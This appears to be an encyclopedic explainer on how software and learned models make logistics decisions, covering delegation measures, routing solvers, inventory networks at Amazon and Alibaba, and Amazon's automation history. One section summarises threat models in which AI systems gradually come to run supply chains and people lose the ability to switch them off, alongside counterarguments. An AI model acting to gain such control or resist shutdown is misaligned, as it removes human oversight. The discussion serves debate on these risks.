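# AI decision-making in logistics, freight routing and supply-chain planning

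## Which decisions move goods, and what does delegating them mean?

Logistics is the storing and moving of goods. Supply-chain planning is deciding in advance what to buy or make, how much, and where it should be when somebody wants it. Retailers, manufacturers, trucking companies, port operators and freight brokers (firms that find trucks for other people's cargo) use software for this. It forecasts demand, writes orders, spreads stock over warehouses, plans routes and assigns workers their next task. Some programs search for a good plan under rules people wrote, others are statistical models fitted to past data, and the newest, language-model agents, read messages and operate other programs. Some firms have a person check each result before anything happens, while others send it straight to a supplier or driver. Both arrangements are called "automated", so the difference is easy to miss.

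### From forecast to doorstep

An online retailer that sells electric kettles might start with a forecast of perhaps 900 sales in November, 300 of them in the west of the country. The forecast doesn't move any goods itself, but nearly every later decision depends on it. The retailer then decides how many kettles to buy and when, which the trade calls replenishment when the purpose is to replace stock that has sold or soon will. If the lead time (the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods) is ten weeks, it has to order the first of November's kettles in August. It also has to pick a supplier. These choices are recorded in a purchase order, the formal document that states the goods, quantity, price and destination. The destination determines which building the goods go to, although it looks like a clerical detail.

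Then the retailer decides how many kettles each warehouse should hold. When a shopper opens the product page, the site promises a delivery date, which commits the retailer before anyone has handled a kettle. Several quick choices follow the sale: which building ships the kettle, whether it shares a box with the shopper's other purchases, which carrier takes it, and by what route. The smallest decisions come last: which worker fetches the kettle from which shelf, and which driver makes the stops in what order. If the kettles do not sell, the retailer also decides on a markdown.

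At Amazon, one group's software covers most of the decisions in this chain. Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, the company's own account, credits its Supply Chain Optimization Technologies team with the forecasts, buying quantities, allocation of stock to warehouses, delivery promises, markdowns and grouping of customer orders. But about 60% of the store's sales came from independent sellers who use Amazon's warehouses and decide for themselves what to sell, how much to send in and what to charge. For most retailers, the decisions are spread across even more companies, since an ocean carrier chooses the ship and a broker may choose the truck.

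Later steps in the chain tend not to correct an earlier error. If the purchase order names the wrong warehouse, the routing software will optimize the route to that warehouse.

### Years, weeks and minutes

Planners usually sort these decisions by how long they last, into strategic, tactical and operational (Biswas, 2000). A firm may not revisit strategic decisions for several years. It makes tactical decisions every few weeks or months, and operational decisions concern what is happening right now. For the kettle, the warehouse sites and the truck fleet are strategic, the orders and stock levels are tactical, and the routes and picking tasks are operational. The boundaries are loose, and *Framework Makes a Solid Supply Chain* (Miller and Liberatore, 2013) counts the allocation of capacity over the next 12 to 18 months as tactical, though that is much longer than a purchase order lasts. More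 usefully, it points out that each level constrains the one below it, so a routing program can only send vans from depots that the firm has already built.

Automation has not spread evenly over the three levels. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021) reviewed research on software agents in supply chains and found that most of it covered short-term tasks: data entry, online negotiation with suppliers, and coordination of production schedules and stock levels. The tactical level, which in that review includes assembling a supply chain for a particular job, was the least explored. The review also warns against ranking the levels by intelligence, because a program that negotiates one purchase may be as sophisticated as one that configures a network.

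*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a reason to expect this pattern to continue. Drexler argues that competition pushes people to let software act directly where speed matters, but that people can choose among options the software proposes when a decision is slow and the stakes are high. His examples are missile guidance and financial trading, but the argument fits freight reasonably well. Picks in a large warehouse happen too fast for people to approve each one, while choosing a warehouse site leaves time for people to compare proposals.

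Small decisions add up, though. Salal Humair, a vice president on the Amazon team, says that a change of a few percentage points in its overall forecast amounts to several warehouses' worth of products. Even if people make all of a firm's strategic decisions, its software can commit comparable sums through many small orders.

### The records that turn a decision into a movement

Warehouse robots aside, software moves goods by writing records that people and machines act on. Three kinds of system hold most of those records.

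- An enterprise resource planning system keeps a firm's orders, stock, invoices and accounts together, and purchase orders normally go out through it.
- A warehouse management system records what arrives, where it sits and what leaves, and it issues the tasks that workers see on their scanners.
- A transportation management system compares routes and carriers, offers the load to the chosen carrier, tracks the shipment and checks the freight bill.

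A supplier ships to the address on the purchase order, and a warehouse picker walks to the shelf shown on the screen. A planning program's practical effect therefore depends on whether it can issue these instructions without a person's approval. A crude reordering rule with permission to issue purchase orders moves more goods than an excellent forecast that stays in a spreadsheet.

Many firms have automated the calculation but not the action that follows. McDaniel (2026), in *Advancing the Mind, Body and Soul of Sentient Operations*, reports on dozens of conversations with supply-chain executives at two conferences held by Gartner, the research firm where he works. Their companies commonly used machine learning to forecast, but most had no autonomous process acting on the forecasts. Asked how much work was autonomous, the executives answered "very little". This evidence is anecdotal, but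 it comes from an adviser whose clients are keen on automation, and he notes in the same article that eight in ten executives in a Gartner survey expected autonomous business to be dominant by 2030. The executives at the conferences repeatedly cited data as an obstacle, because the same field may hold different values in different business units, or wrong ones. A program that issues orders will act on bad data that a planner could often work around.

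### Three degrees of delegation

In the most limited arrangement, the software only advises. It might propose ordering 400 kettles, but no order goes out until a person accepts or changes the number. In the second, the software acts unless a person steps in. It might send orders at six each evening except those a planner has stopped, or send every order within set limits and hold the rest. In the third and least supervised arrangement, nobody reviews individual actions, though managers may still look at monthly totals. From here on, a delegated decision means one that software makes and that takes effect without a person approving it first. The second and third arrangements both involve delegated decisions.

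A rough way to tell the three arrangements apart is to ask what would happen if all the planners went home. Under the first, orders would pile up unsent. Under the other two, orders would go out as usual, but only one of these arrangements requires a person to monitor them.

Other writers divide the scale differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for the human: in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (watching and handling exceptions) and over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). The industry term "touchless planning" mostly means the last of these; the trade magazine Supply Chain Xchange describes planners who guide the system instead of making every decision themselves. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), finer scales go back to a ten-level one that Sheridan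 and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels, named for the user's role. At the fourth, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only about failures and risky steps. At the fifth, the user is an observer with an activity log and an off switch.

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish authority, meaning which decisions a system may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in operation. A purchasing agent might have authority to spend £50,000 and still ask a planner about every order. They propose measuring autonomy task by task from logged interactions, based on whether someone handed the task over entirely, the system stopped to consult, or the two worked on it jointly. They tried the score in a simulation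 of the beer distribution game, a classic exercise in which a chain of firms from shop to factory order from one another. Greater autonomy was only weakly linked to cost, and it helped the firms nearer the factory but hurt those nearer the customer. A high degree of delegation is therefore not by itself evidence that the software is good or bad.

Firms also move along the scale. In Amazon's early trials, people could override the new buying algorithms, but the company says they did so only a small percentage of the time. Around 2014, it fully automated whole product categories. A low override rate is a good reason to remove the reviewer only if the reviewer was paying attention. Amazon also had evidence from the trials themselves, which were randomized and compared products managed by the algorithms with products that staff managed in the old way.

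### Measuring delegation, and the planner who does not read

Three measures recur in the evidence. The **touchless share** is the fraction of orders, plans or shipments that software computes and that are then carried out without a person editing or approving them. The **override rate** is the fraction of the software's outputs that people change. The **detection lag** is the time between goods going to the wrong place and a responsible person learning of it.

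When planners touch fewer orders, they do not necessarily override fewer or discover errors more slowly. Suppose two retailers each issue 1,000 purchase orders a week. At retailer A, the software drafts every order and a planner must click to approve it. She spends an hour on the batch, changes 20 orders and approves the other 980 without reading them. At retailer B, the software sends 900 orders by itself and holds 100 that exceed some limit. A planner spends an hour on those 100 and also changes 20.

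| | Retailer A | Retailer B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per week | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Orders sent with no edit or approval | 0 | 900 |
| Touchless share | 0% | 90% |
| Orders changed | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Planner's time per order handled | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds |

Retailer A has complete human control on paper, but its planner is a formality for 98% of orders. Retailer B has very little human control on paper, but its planner looks harder at the orders most likely to be wrong. The override rate does not distinguish the two firms, and it depends on which orders are counted. B's planner changed 2% of all the orders the software produced but 20% of those she saw, and a company could truthfully publish either figure.

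Suppose a wrong warehouse code gets into the kettle's record, and 400 kettles that Bristol needs go to Leeds. The quantity is ordinary, so A's planner approves the order and B's software sends it. The clerk in Leeds finds that the delivery matches the purchase order, which also lists Leeds. Nobody asks what went wrong until Bristol runs out twelve days later. The detection lag is twelve days at both firms, although A's touchless share is 0% and B's is 90%. A daily comparison of planned and actual stock in each building might have cut the lag to a day at either firm. The planner's approval didn't shorten the lag, which depended on the checks after the order went out.

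The figures are made up, but the planner's habit is familiar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. People miss problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. The strength of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. Much of this evidence comes from aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, so it makes the example plausible but doesn't show how often purchasing staff behave this way. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that a record of someone accepting an output does not establish that the output is correct. It also cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations whether or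 not they were right, so adding a paragraph of reasons beside each order may not fix the problem.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that case-by-case approval decays into rubber-stamping under heavy throughput. Its remedies include auditing a sample of approvals and asking reviewers for a written reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. More capable automation may also weaken human oversight. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), it makes it harder for people to step in reliably, because it leaves them least prepared for the rare cases that need them.

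### Why the question comes up in debates about advanced AI

Some argue that an advanced AI might not have to seize control of physical resources, since a system that already steered goods would have some from the start. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how people could lose control gradually. In their account, firms that refuse to rely on AI lose to firms that do, AI systems come to run "vast supply chains beyond any human's capacity", people lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes too costly to consider. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that an economy built around AI activity might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive.

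Others reply that narrow software spread over many firms gives no single system such power. Robin Hanson, an economist who discusses Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, agrees that AI is safer as many specific services, often from separate suppliers, each with a task too narrow to let it take over. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that AI will keep growing more capable but deny that this must give it more power. They would withhold that power with familiar engineering: audits, automatic cut-offs, and access only to what a task requires. They too consider human approval of every action a weak safeguard, because either people start approving everything automatically or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. Hanson also quotes critics of the many-services view, who expect unified agents to outperform collections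 of narrow services and eventually replace them.

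## How do solvers and learned models choose routes and order quantities?

Most of the narrow programs that manage the flow of goods today are either solvers or learned policies. A solver searches for a good plan, given an objective and constraints that people have written down. A learned policy is a rule for acting, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to past data or a simulation. Solvers still outperform learned policies on the standard routing benchmarks. For order quantities, the balance has shifted toward learned policies. Amazon tested one against its production system several years ago, and by October 2025 Alibaba was using one for every product it sells itself on Tmall, its consumer shopping platform.

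### Four stops and one van

In the vehicle routing problem, a firm has a depot, a fleet of vans with limited space, and a list of customers who each want a known amount of goods. If c(i, j) is the cost of driving from place i to place j, the objective is to minimize the sum of c(i, j) over every leg the vans drive. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the constraints: exactly one van visits each customer, a van that arrives somewhere also leaves, no van carries more than it can hold, and every route connects to the depot. Without the last constraint, a plan could satisfy the others but include a loop of customers that no van ever reaches. Many firms have other constraints too, such as the hours when a customer will accept a delivery.

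Suppose one van has to visit four stops and come back, with these distances in kilometers:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| A | | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | | | 4 | 5 |
| C | | | | 3 |

The van can visit the four stops in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 sequences, few enough to check by hand. With 20 stops there are about 2.4 quintillion sequences, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 77 years to check them all. With several vans, the firm also has to decide which van takes which stops.

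Most routing software therefore relies on heuristics, methods that tend to find good plans quickly but don't guarantee how good those plans are. One kind starts from any complete route and tries small changes. If the customers booked in the order A, C, B, D, driving in that order takes 4 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 24 km. Swapping C and B shortens the route to 20 km (A, B, C, D), and then swapping C and D shortens it to 18 km (A, B, D, C). No further swap helps, so the program stops. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual moves, including exchanging two stops, relocating one, and "2-opt", which cuts two legs and reverses the stretch between them.

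Branch and bound can prove that 18 km is the shortest possible length, which the swaps don't do. It splits the possible routes into groups and calculates, for each group, a length that no route in it can beat. For the six routes that go to D first, the first leg is 6 km and four legs remain. No leg in the table is shorter than 3 km, so each of these routes takes at least 18 km. The program already has an 18 km route, so it can discard all six without examining any of them. For routes that start with B, the same sum gives 5 + 12 = 17 km, so the program has to split this group further. If the van goes to B and then A, it has driven 8 km. The next leg must go to C or D and takes at least 5 km, and the last two legs take at least 3 km each, which makes at least 19 km. The program discards that group too. Once it has discarded every group, it has proved that no route is shorter than 18 km.

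Proving that a solution is optimal takes too long on large problems. According to *TuneNSearch* (2025), a general-purpose exact solver that uses a refined form of branch and bound becomes impractical beyond a few hundred stops.

Simple swapping can get stuck on a route that no single swap improves, even though a better route exists. The leading heuristics have ways to escape such routes, and *Rethinking Positional Encoding for Neural Vehicle Routing* (2026) describes two of them. Hybrid genetic search keeps many plans at once, combines parts of different plans and improves the results with local moves. Slack induction by string removals (SISRs) removes strings of neighboring stops from a plan and reinserts them. Much of these programs' strength comes from the number of plans they examine. On problems with 500 customers, SISRs can examine more than 270,000 plans a second, according to *Neural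 Deconstruction Search for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Hottung, Wong-Chung and Tierney, 2025).

### How much to order when demand is uncertain

A routing program usually treats the day's deliveries as known, but a buyer has to choose an order quantity before anyone knows the demand. The simplest version of that choice is called the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the morning's papers before finding out how many people want one.

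Suppose that each lost sale costs 6 and each leftover unit costs 2. Demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. It is tempting to order 100. But consider one more unit. It has roughly an even chance of selling, so it saves about 0.5 × 6 = 3 on average and wastes about 0.5 × 2 = 1. It is worth ordering, and so is the next one, until the expected saving has fallen to the expected waste. If F(Q) is the probability that demand is Q or less, that happens when

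6 × (1 − F(Q)) = 2 × F(Q), which gives F(Q) = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

The buyer should therefore order enough to cover demand 75% of the time. On a normal curve, that point lies 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so the order is 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that F(Q), the chance of covering demand, should equal the cost of having one unit too few divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one too many.

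A shop that reorders every week also has to count the stock already on its way. The usual rule, called base stock, sets a target for stock on hand plus stock on order, and each order is max(target − total inventory, 0). Suppose the demand above is weekly, deliveries take three weeks, and the 2 is now the weekly cost of carrying an unsold unit. The target has to cover four weeks of demand, because next week's order won't arrive until then. If the weeks are independent, demand over four weeks has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 40, so the target is the 75% point, about 427. A shop with 150 units on the shelf and 200 on the way orders 77. If it has 450 in total, it orders nothing.

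A base-stock rule is provably optimal if customers wait for goods that are out of stock, but Maggiar and colleagues cite research estimating that only about 17% would delay a purchase. When sales are lost and deliveries take time, the rule is only an approximation, and it gets worse as deliveries get slower. In Maggiar and colleagues' simulations, a neural network earned 0.8% more than the base-stock rule with a lead time of two periods and 5.7% more with seven, even though the rule used the true distribution of demand and the network used only the last 32 observations.

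Retailers commonly choose order quantities in two steps, which researchers call "predict, then optimize". One program forecasts demand, and another turns the forecast into an order quantity with a formula such as the newsvendor rule.

### Amazon trains a network on replayed history

In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) merged the two steps. Their network takes in a product's past demand, price, cost, stock and incoming orders, along with details such as the time to the next public holiday, and outputs how many units to buy that week. Each week's score, or reward, is the cash flow, calculated as the price times the units sold minus the unit cost times the units ordered. They trained the network to maximize the total reward over many weeks, with later cash discounted.

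The researchers assumed that Amazon's orders did not influence demand, prices or costs. This let them train the network by replaying a product's history and working out what would have happened with different orders. They treated prices as the result of matching competitors, which makes the assumption about prices more plausible.

Past sales are a poor record of demand, though. A shop that stocked 50 units and sold all 50 may have missed another 30 customers or none. Amazon can see how many people viewed a product's page while it was out of stock, and the researchers multiplied those views by the product's usual purchase rate. For example, if 5% of viewers normally buy and 400 people viewed the page during a stockout, the simulator adds 20 units to that week's recorded sales. A network trained on uncorrected sales would tend to underorder the products that had run out.

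Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying variations and seeing which ones score better. Here the researchers could calculate the improvement directly, because every step from the network's weights to the total reward is arithmetic. Next week's stock is this week's stock minus sales plus deliveries, and the cash flow follows from the stock. Calculus then gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the total reward. The training program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that increases the reward, replays the history and repeats. This method is called differentiating through the simulator.

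The team trained on 104 weeks of data from a sample of 80,000 products and tested on 19 later weeks. They scored each policy against an imaginary buyer with perfect foresight, whose reward counted as 100. When every policy started with stock built up by a newsvendor rule, the network scored 79 and the newsvendor rule 65. But a newsvendor rule adjusted for lead times scored 74, which means that much of the network's apparent advantage came from the weakness of the standard rule.

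The real-world test is better evidence. For 26 weeks, Amazon randomly divided 10,000 products between the network and its production system, which used a newsvendor policy. The network held about 12% less inventory, with a stated margin of plus or minus 6 percentage points, and revenue did not differ significantly. Few results in this field rest on a randomized trial at a working retailer. However, the test covered a tiny part of Amazon's catalog and was too short to show how the network would handle a shock on the scale of a pandemic. Amazon has also changed its ordering since then.

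### Alibaba builds the base-stock rule into the network

Amazon's network could output any order quantity. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), written from inside the project, describes Alibaba's more conservative approach. Alibaba's network outputs a target inventory level, and a fixed formula orders max(target − total inventory, 0). This is the ordinary base-stock rule, except that the target responds to 190 pieces of information about the product. A second restriction builds the target from five inputs: recent past demand, longer-term past demand, near forecasts, distant forecasts and a constant. The network sets only the weight of each input.

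These restrictions make sensible behavior easy to learn but do not guarantee it. The stock level is also an input to the network, so the network could in principle raise the target whenever stock rose and cancel out the formula. Xie and colleagues argue that the formula's benefit comes during training, when it helps the network avoid obvious mistakes such as placing a large order for a product that already fills the warehouse.

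Their offline test used 55,000 product histories of 90 days each, from July to September 2024, with 50,000 for training the networks and 5,000 for deciding when to stop training. They then tested the networks on 5,000 histories from early 2025. The restricted network learned by DDPG, a standard method that estimates the future cost of each possible order. Without the restrictions, DDPG had a share of out-of-stock days 10.1 percentage points higher and held each unit 6.1 days longer. The restricted network also did better overall than Amazon's method of differentiating through a simulator, though by much less. The best version of Amazon's method had a share of out-of-stock days 2.2 points higher than the restricted network's but held stock for 2.8 fewer days.

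Alibaba then rolled DeepStock out in stages and made three comparisons along the way.

| Period | Products under DeepStock | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after | Stockout rate down 0.83%; stock held 9.5 days less |
| April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products | A simulation of the old policy in the same month | Stock held 1 day less (imported) and 2 days less (domestic); no clear change in stockouts |
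| July and August 2025 | Imported products only in this comparison | The same months of 2024 | Stock held for 20% less time; stockouts not noticeably worse |

The first result is the most impressive but probably the least representative, because Alibaba deliberately picked products with serious inventory problems for the pilot, and some of them would likely have improved anyway. The April figures better indicate the typical gain, although they depend on how accurately the company simulated its old policy. Alibaba's estimate of the financial benefit is also modest, with the reduction in stock valued at 350 million yuan, out of an assumed 5 billion, and the yearly saving in the cost of capital at about 13.3 million yuan.

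By October 2025, DeepStock handled replenishment for all the products that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. This does not include independent merchants' stock. The network computes every order for Alibaba's own products, but Xie and colleagues do not report how many a person edits or approves, so the touchless share may be below 100%.

The single model also changed staffing needs. Alibaba's earlier learned policies needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists, while engineers could maintain the conventional forecasting system with the help of one or two scientists. That expense had kept much of the catalog on the conventional system. Alibaba now aims to retrain one network every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data.

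### People choose the objective

The newsvendor order of 113 depends on someone's judgment that a lost sale costs three times as much as a leftover unit. If a finance director swaps the two costs, the same formula and forecast produce an order of about 87. Similarly, if a manager promises stop D the first delivery of the day, the shortest permitted route in the example grows from 18 to 20 km. The solver will find that route, but it doesn't assess whether the promise was worth the extra distance.

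Learned policies also depend on such choices, though the choices are harder to see. Someone must decide what the stock left on the last day of Amazon's simulation is worth. Madeka and colleagues note that a network buys less if it is trained with that stock valued at zero, and more if it is trained with a high resale price.

Whether DeepStock or Amazon's method is better for Alibaba depends partly on how the company weighs stockouts against holding time. In the offline test, one percentage point fewer out-of-stock days counted as much as about two fewer days of holding stock, and DeepStock did better at that rate. Amazon's method held stock for 2.8 fewer days but had 2.2 percentage points more out-of-stock days, so it would do better on the same figures if each point were worth only one day. The policies were trained for the two-day rate, however, so retraining might change the order again.

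Xie and colleagues also report that when staff set goals for service or stock turnover in Alibaba's operating system, the system automatically turns them into weights in the reward used for training. This is convenient, and it means a manager can shift the orders for a million product-warehouse pairs at the next retraining without ever looking at an individual order.

### Learned routing has not caught up

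Ba and colleagues count 344 neural-network methods for routing. Many of them look excellent on the field's usual tests, which scatter stops evenly over a square. One network, BQ, produced tours 0.35% longer than the reference solver's for 100 stops and 2.3% longer for 1,000.

Real customers cluster in towns and along roads, so Ba and colleagues tested the published networks, without retraining, on 228 single-vehicle problems, including national maps and industrial layouts resembling circuit boards. The gap is how much longer the networks' routes were, on average, than the best known routes.

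| Method | Type | Average gap | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | Conventional solver | 0.03% | 228 |
| DRHG | Network that repeatedly improves a route | 1.71% | 228 |
| L2R | Network that builds a route once | 8.06% | 228 |
| BQ | Network that builds a route once | 14.02% | 164 |
| Random insertion | Simple rule | 14.12% | 228 |
| Nearest neighbor | Simple rule | 25.88% | 228 |

BQ did about as well as a rule that takes the stops in random order and inserts each one where it adds the least distance, but BQ failed on 64 problems that the rule handled. The comparison slightly disadvantages the networks because Ba and colleagues turned off extras such as a final round of swaps. The best network's average gap was still more than fifty times that of LKH-3.

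The networks' main advantage is speed. On problems with 10,000 to 100,000 stops, the network L2R took about two and a half minutes on average, while the conventional solver LKH-3 took about four hours. However, LKH-3's routes were within 0.1% of the best known, and L2R's were 8.5% longer. A carrier that plans overnight would prefer the shorter routes. One that has to replan while the vans are out might accept the longer ones, but it could also stop a conventional solver early, so the comparison with the four-hour run overstates the network's advantage.

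The strongest recent results come from hybrids. Hottung and colleagues use a network to find weak parts of an existing plan and choose which customers to remove, and a simple rule then puts each one back in the cheapest available place. The rule is fast enough to test 120,000 plans a second, compared with about 10,000 for an earlier network that builds whole routes. Their method matched or beat hybrid genetic search and SISRs on three kinds of routing problem in similar running time. However, the network was trained on the same kind of problem used in the tests, and Ba and colleagues found that learned methods were weakest on unfamiliar maps.

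*Learning to Segment for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) adds a learned component to three existing solvers and reports that it improved all three. The method also beat hybrid genetic search, a well-known solver, on larger problems. This is a real gain, but larger problems may be where hybrid genetic search performs worst. In Ba and colleagues' tests with several vehicles, it had an average gap of 3.6% on problems with 1,000 to 10,000 stops, while AILS-II, a conventional solver that few machine-learning papers use for comparison, had a gap of 1.6%. In a third kind of hybrid, the solver still chooses the routes, but a language model designs its heuristics, as in *Enhancing CVRP Solver through LLM-driven Automatic Heuristic Design* (2026).

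DeepStock is also a hybrid, with a neural network inside a formula from the 1950s. It has the widest documented use of any learned system for ordering, perhaps partly because it keeps so much of the older theory.

### What each family needs, and how each one fails

An exact solver can prove that a plan is the best one for the problem as written, a guarantee that no learned policy offers. But if the travel times it is given are wrong, its route may not be the best one in practice. A heuristic solver can't prove that its plan is the best, but it still checks each plan against the constraints, such as a van's stated capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds no general assurance that training will reach the best policy once a problem has too many situations to list in a table. Training can also settle on a poor policy without any sign that something went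 wrong.

Solvers and learned policies differ in when they do their computation and what data they need. A solver needs only the day's addresses, quantities and costs, with no historical data, but it starts a new search for every problem. A learned policy does the heavy computation beforehand, during training. One training run at Alibaba took about 24 hours, and the offline test allowed ten consecutive runs for each version. Once trained, the network computes an order in a single pass, which suits a retailer placing a million orders. A small firm with a few hundred products and two years of patchy sales records has too little data to train such a network, and the newsvendor formula will probably serve it better.

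Decisions from the older methods are easier to explain. A planner who doubts an order of 113 can look at the forecast and the two costs and see which one seems wrong. With a routing solver, she can forbid a road, run the program again and see how much the ban adds to the cost. A network that outputs only a quantity gives her nothing to check. DeepStock's formula helps partly, because she can compare the target with the stock in the warehouse, but the reasons for the target lie in a network that may have billions of parameters. Maggiar and colleagues regard this as a practical obstacle because coworkers hesitate to adopt a system that breaks rules they consider obvious, such as buying less when there is more on the shelf.

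The difference is widest in conditions that nobody prepared for. Maggiar and colleagues trained ordering networks on half a year of sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, a period that did not include Christmas. They then simulated the networks' orders over the following years, which included several Christmases and the earthquake of April 2016. Most of the networks coped, but a few failed badly. After the earthquake emptied the simulated shelves, one network placed large orders that left it with more stock than in any of its training data. Its outputs at those stock levels were essentially noise, and it kept ordering. The added stock took it even further outside the range of its training data, and its orders grew without limit.

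Among 200 networks that each learned from 1,000 products, the median reward was about 2,200, but the average was about −735,000 because a handful of networks ordered far too much. Someone who tried two or three of these networks could easily have concluded that the method was safe. Training on 10,000 products mostly fixed the problem, bringing the average close to the median. A penalty during training also mostly fixed it. The penalty applied to any network whose orders rose as its stock rose, or fell by more than one unit for each extra unit in stock, and it barely reduced performance in ordinary conditions.

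A base-stock rule with a fixed target cannot keep ordering without limit like this, because it stops when total inventory reaches the target. The target can still be much too high after an earthquake if it comes from a forecast that treats a week of panic buying as lasting demand. But the rule then places only one oversized order, followed by an order of zero, and a planner can spot the error by looking at the target.

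## How much of Amazon's buying and stock placement does software decide?

Amazon says its software decides what to buy, how much, and which warehouses to put it in. Former employees broadly confirm this for the goods that Amazon resells itself. But Amazon has not published the share of purchase orders that go out without human changes, so the evidence consists of company articles, interviews with former staff and job advertisements.

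### From spreadsheets to automatic orders

In 2011, when Amazon's revenue was nearly $48 billion, people still managed much of its stock with spreadsheets. Deepak Bhatia, who joined that year and later led the Supply Chain Optimization Technologies group (SCOT), told Amazon Science that the groups managing inventory already had an "illusion of control" over Amazon's large range of products.

Employees called vendor managers used to do much of Amazon's buying and stock placement. The one responsible for Tide detergent, for example, worked out how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price with the manufacturer and placed the orders. Amazon's leaders began to ask in 2012 whether people needed to do this, according to *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt in TheWrap from journalist Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*. Ralf Herbrich,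 who became director of machine learning that November, found that textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what the human buyers had achieved.

At first, the forecasts were only suggestions on the vendor managers' screens. SCOT's randomized trials began with media products, and the group then extended the approach to groceries and other consumables. When someone in a high-level meeting proposed automating these categories completely, someone else predicted that "all hell will break loose". Amazon automated them anyway, around 2014. Amazon Science reports that products were in stock more often and costs fell, but gives no figures.

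The trials were good evidence for the algorithms, but weaker evidence for letting them run without human corrections. They compared the old method with algorithms that people could correct, and Amazon has not described a trial that compared the algorithms with and without those corrections. Even a few overrides could matter a great deal if they stopped the worst orders.

### Hands off the wheel

In 2015, the program became known as Hands off the Wheel. According to Kantrowitz, senior managers set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that should be fully automatic. They discouraged manual changes, some of which required approval from a category manager, who ran a whole product line.

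Former and current employees had told Bloomberg much the same in June 2018, in a report the Los Angeles Times published as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*. In the early days, a manager could simply raise the order if a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and people became reluctant to do so.

Around 2016, Amazon stopped having its vendor managers negotiate "lightning deals", which are short promotional sales, with suppliers. A handbag maker that wanted one, for example, logged into a portal that determined, without haggling, whether Amazon would accept the offer and how many units it would take.

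Amazon does not dispute the outline, and its executives used the phrase "hands-off-the-wheel" in the title of a June 2022 talk. The company objects more to the idea that it was replacing people. Amazon (2020) says the aim was to free staff to build new products. Kantrowitz's reporting partly supports this, since many vendor managers moved into jobs developing products and programs. But the buying teams shrank. In TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, a former vendor manager describes categories that went from 12 people to three in two years.

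Amazon presents the rarity of overrides in the trials as a sign that the algorithms worked, which is reasonable because people could still override them freely. According to the press accounts, managers later had to defend each change, so a low override rate after that could also mean they had stopped bothering to make changes. The two explanations may both be true. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, complained to Kantrowitz about losing the freedom to choose quantities, but she told Bloomberg that the software was better at the job.

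### A single forecasting model

To order stock automatically, Amazon needed product forecasts that no person would check. In 2008, it used standard statistical methods to project future sales from past ones. These did badly on new products and on seasonal ones such as winter coats, so the team kept adding special components. The resulting patchwork of methods became very hard to maintain, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm*.

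Kari Torkkola, one of the scientists, noticed that products in different categories often behave alike. He pooled their data in a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. It could forecast sales of a new laptop partly from how earlier laptops had sold at launch. Torkkola's first neural networks, in 2014 and 2015, did no better than the forest. Forecasts improved when the team trained a network on quantile loss, which penalizes forecasts that are too low at a different rate from those that are too high.

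In the newsvendor example, the buyer wanted a quantity that would cover demand 75% of the time. If the network's estimate of that quantity is q and demand turns out to be y, the loss is

0.75 × (y − q) if demand is higher, and 0.25 × (q − y) if it is lower.

If the network estimates 113, the loss is 7.5 when demand is 123 and 2.5 when demand is 103. The penalty for an estimate that is too low is three times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, which matches the ratio of the cost of a lost sale to that of a leftover unit. Training therefore pushes the network toward the figure a buyer needs, which is usually not the average.

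Amazon credits this change with a 15-fold improvement in accuracy but does not say how it measured accuracy. The number is hard to take literally, because some variation in demand is random and no model can predict it. By 2018, a single network design that chose its own inputs outperformed a dozen older systems. The forecasting team grew from ten people, none of them scientists, to nearly 200.

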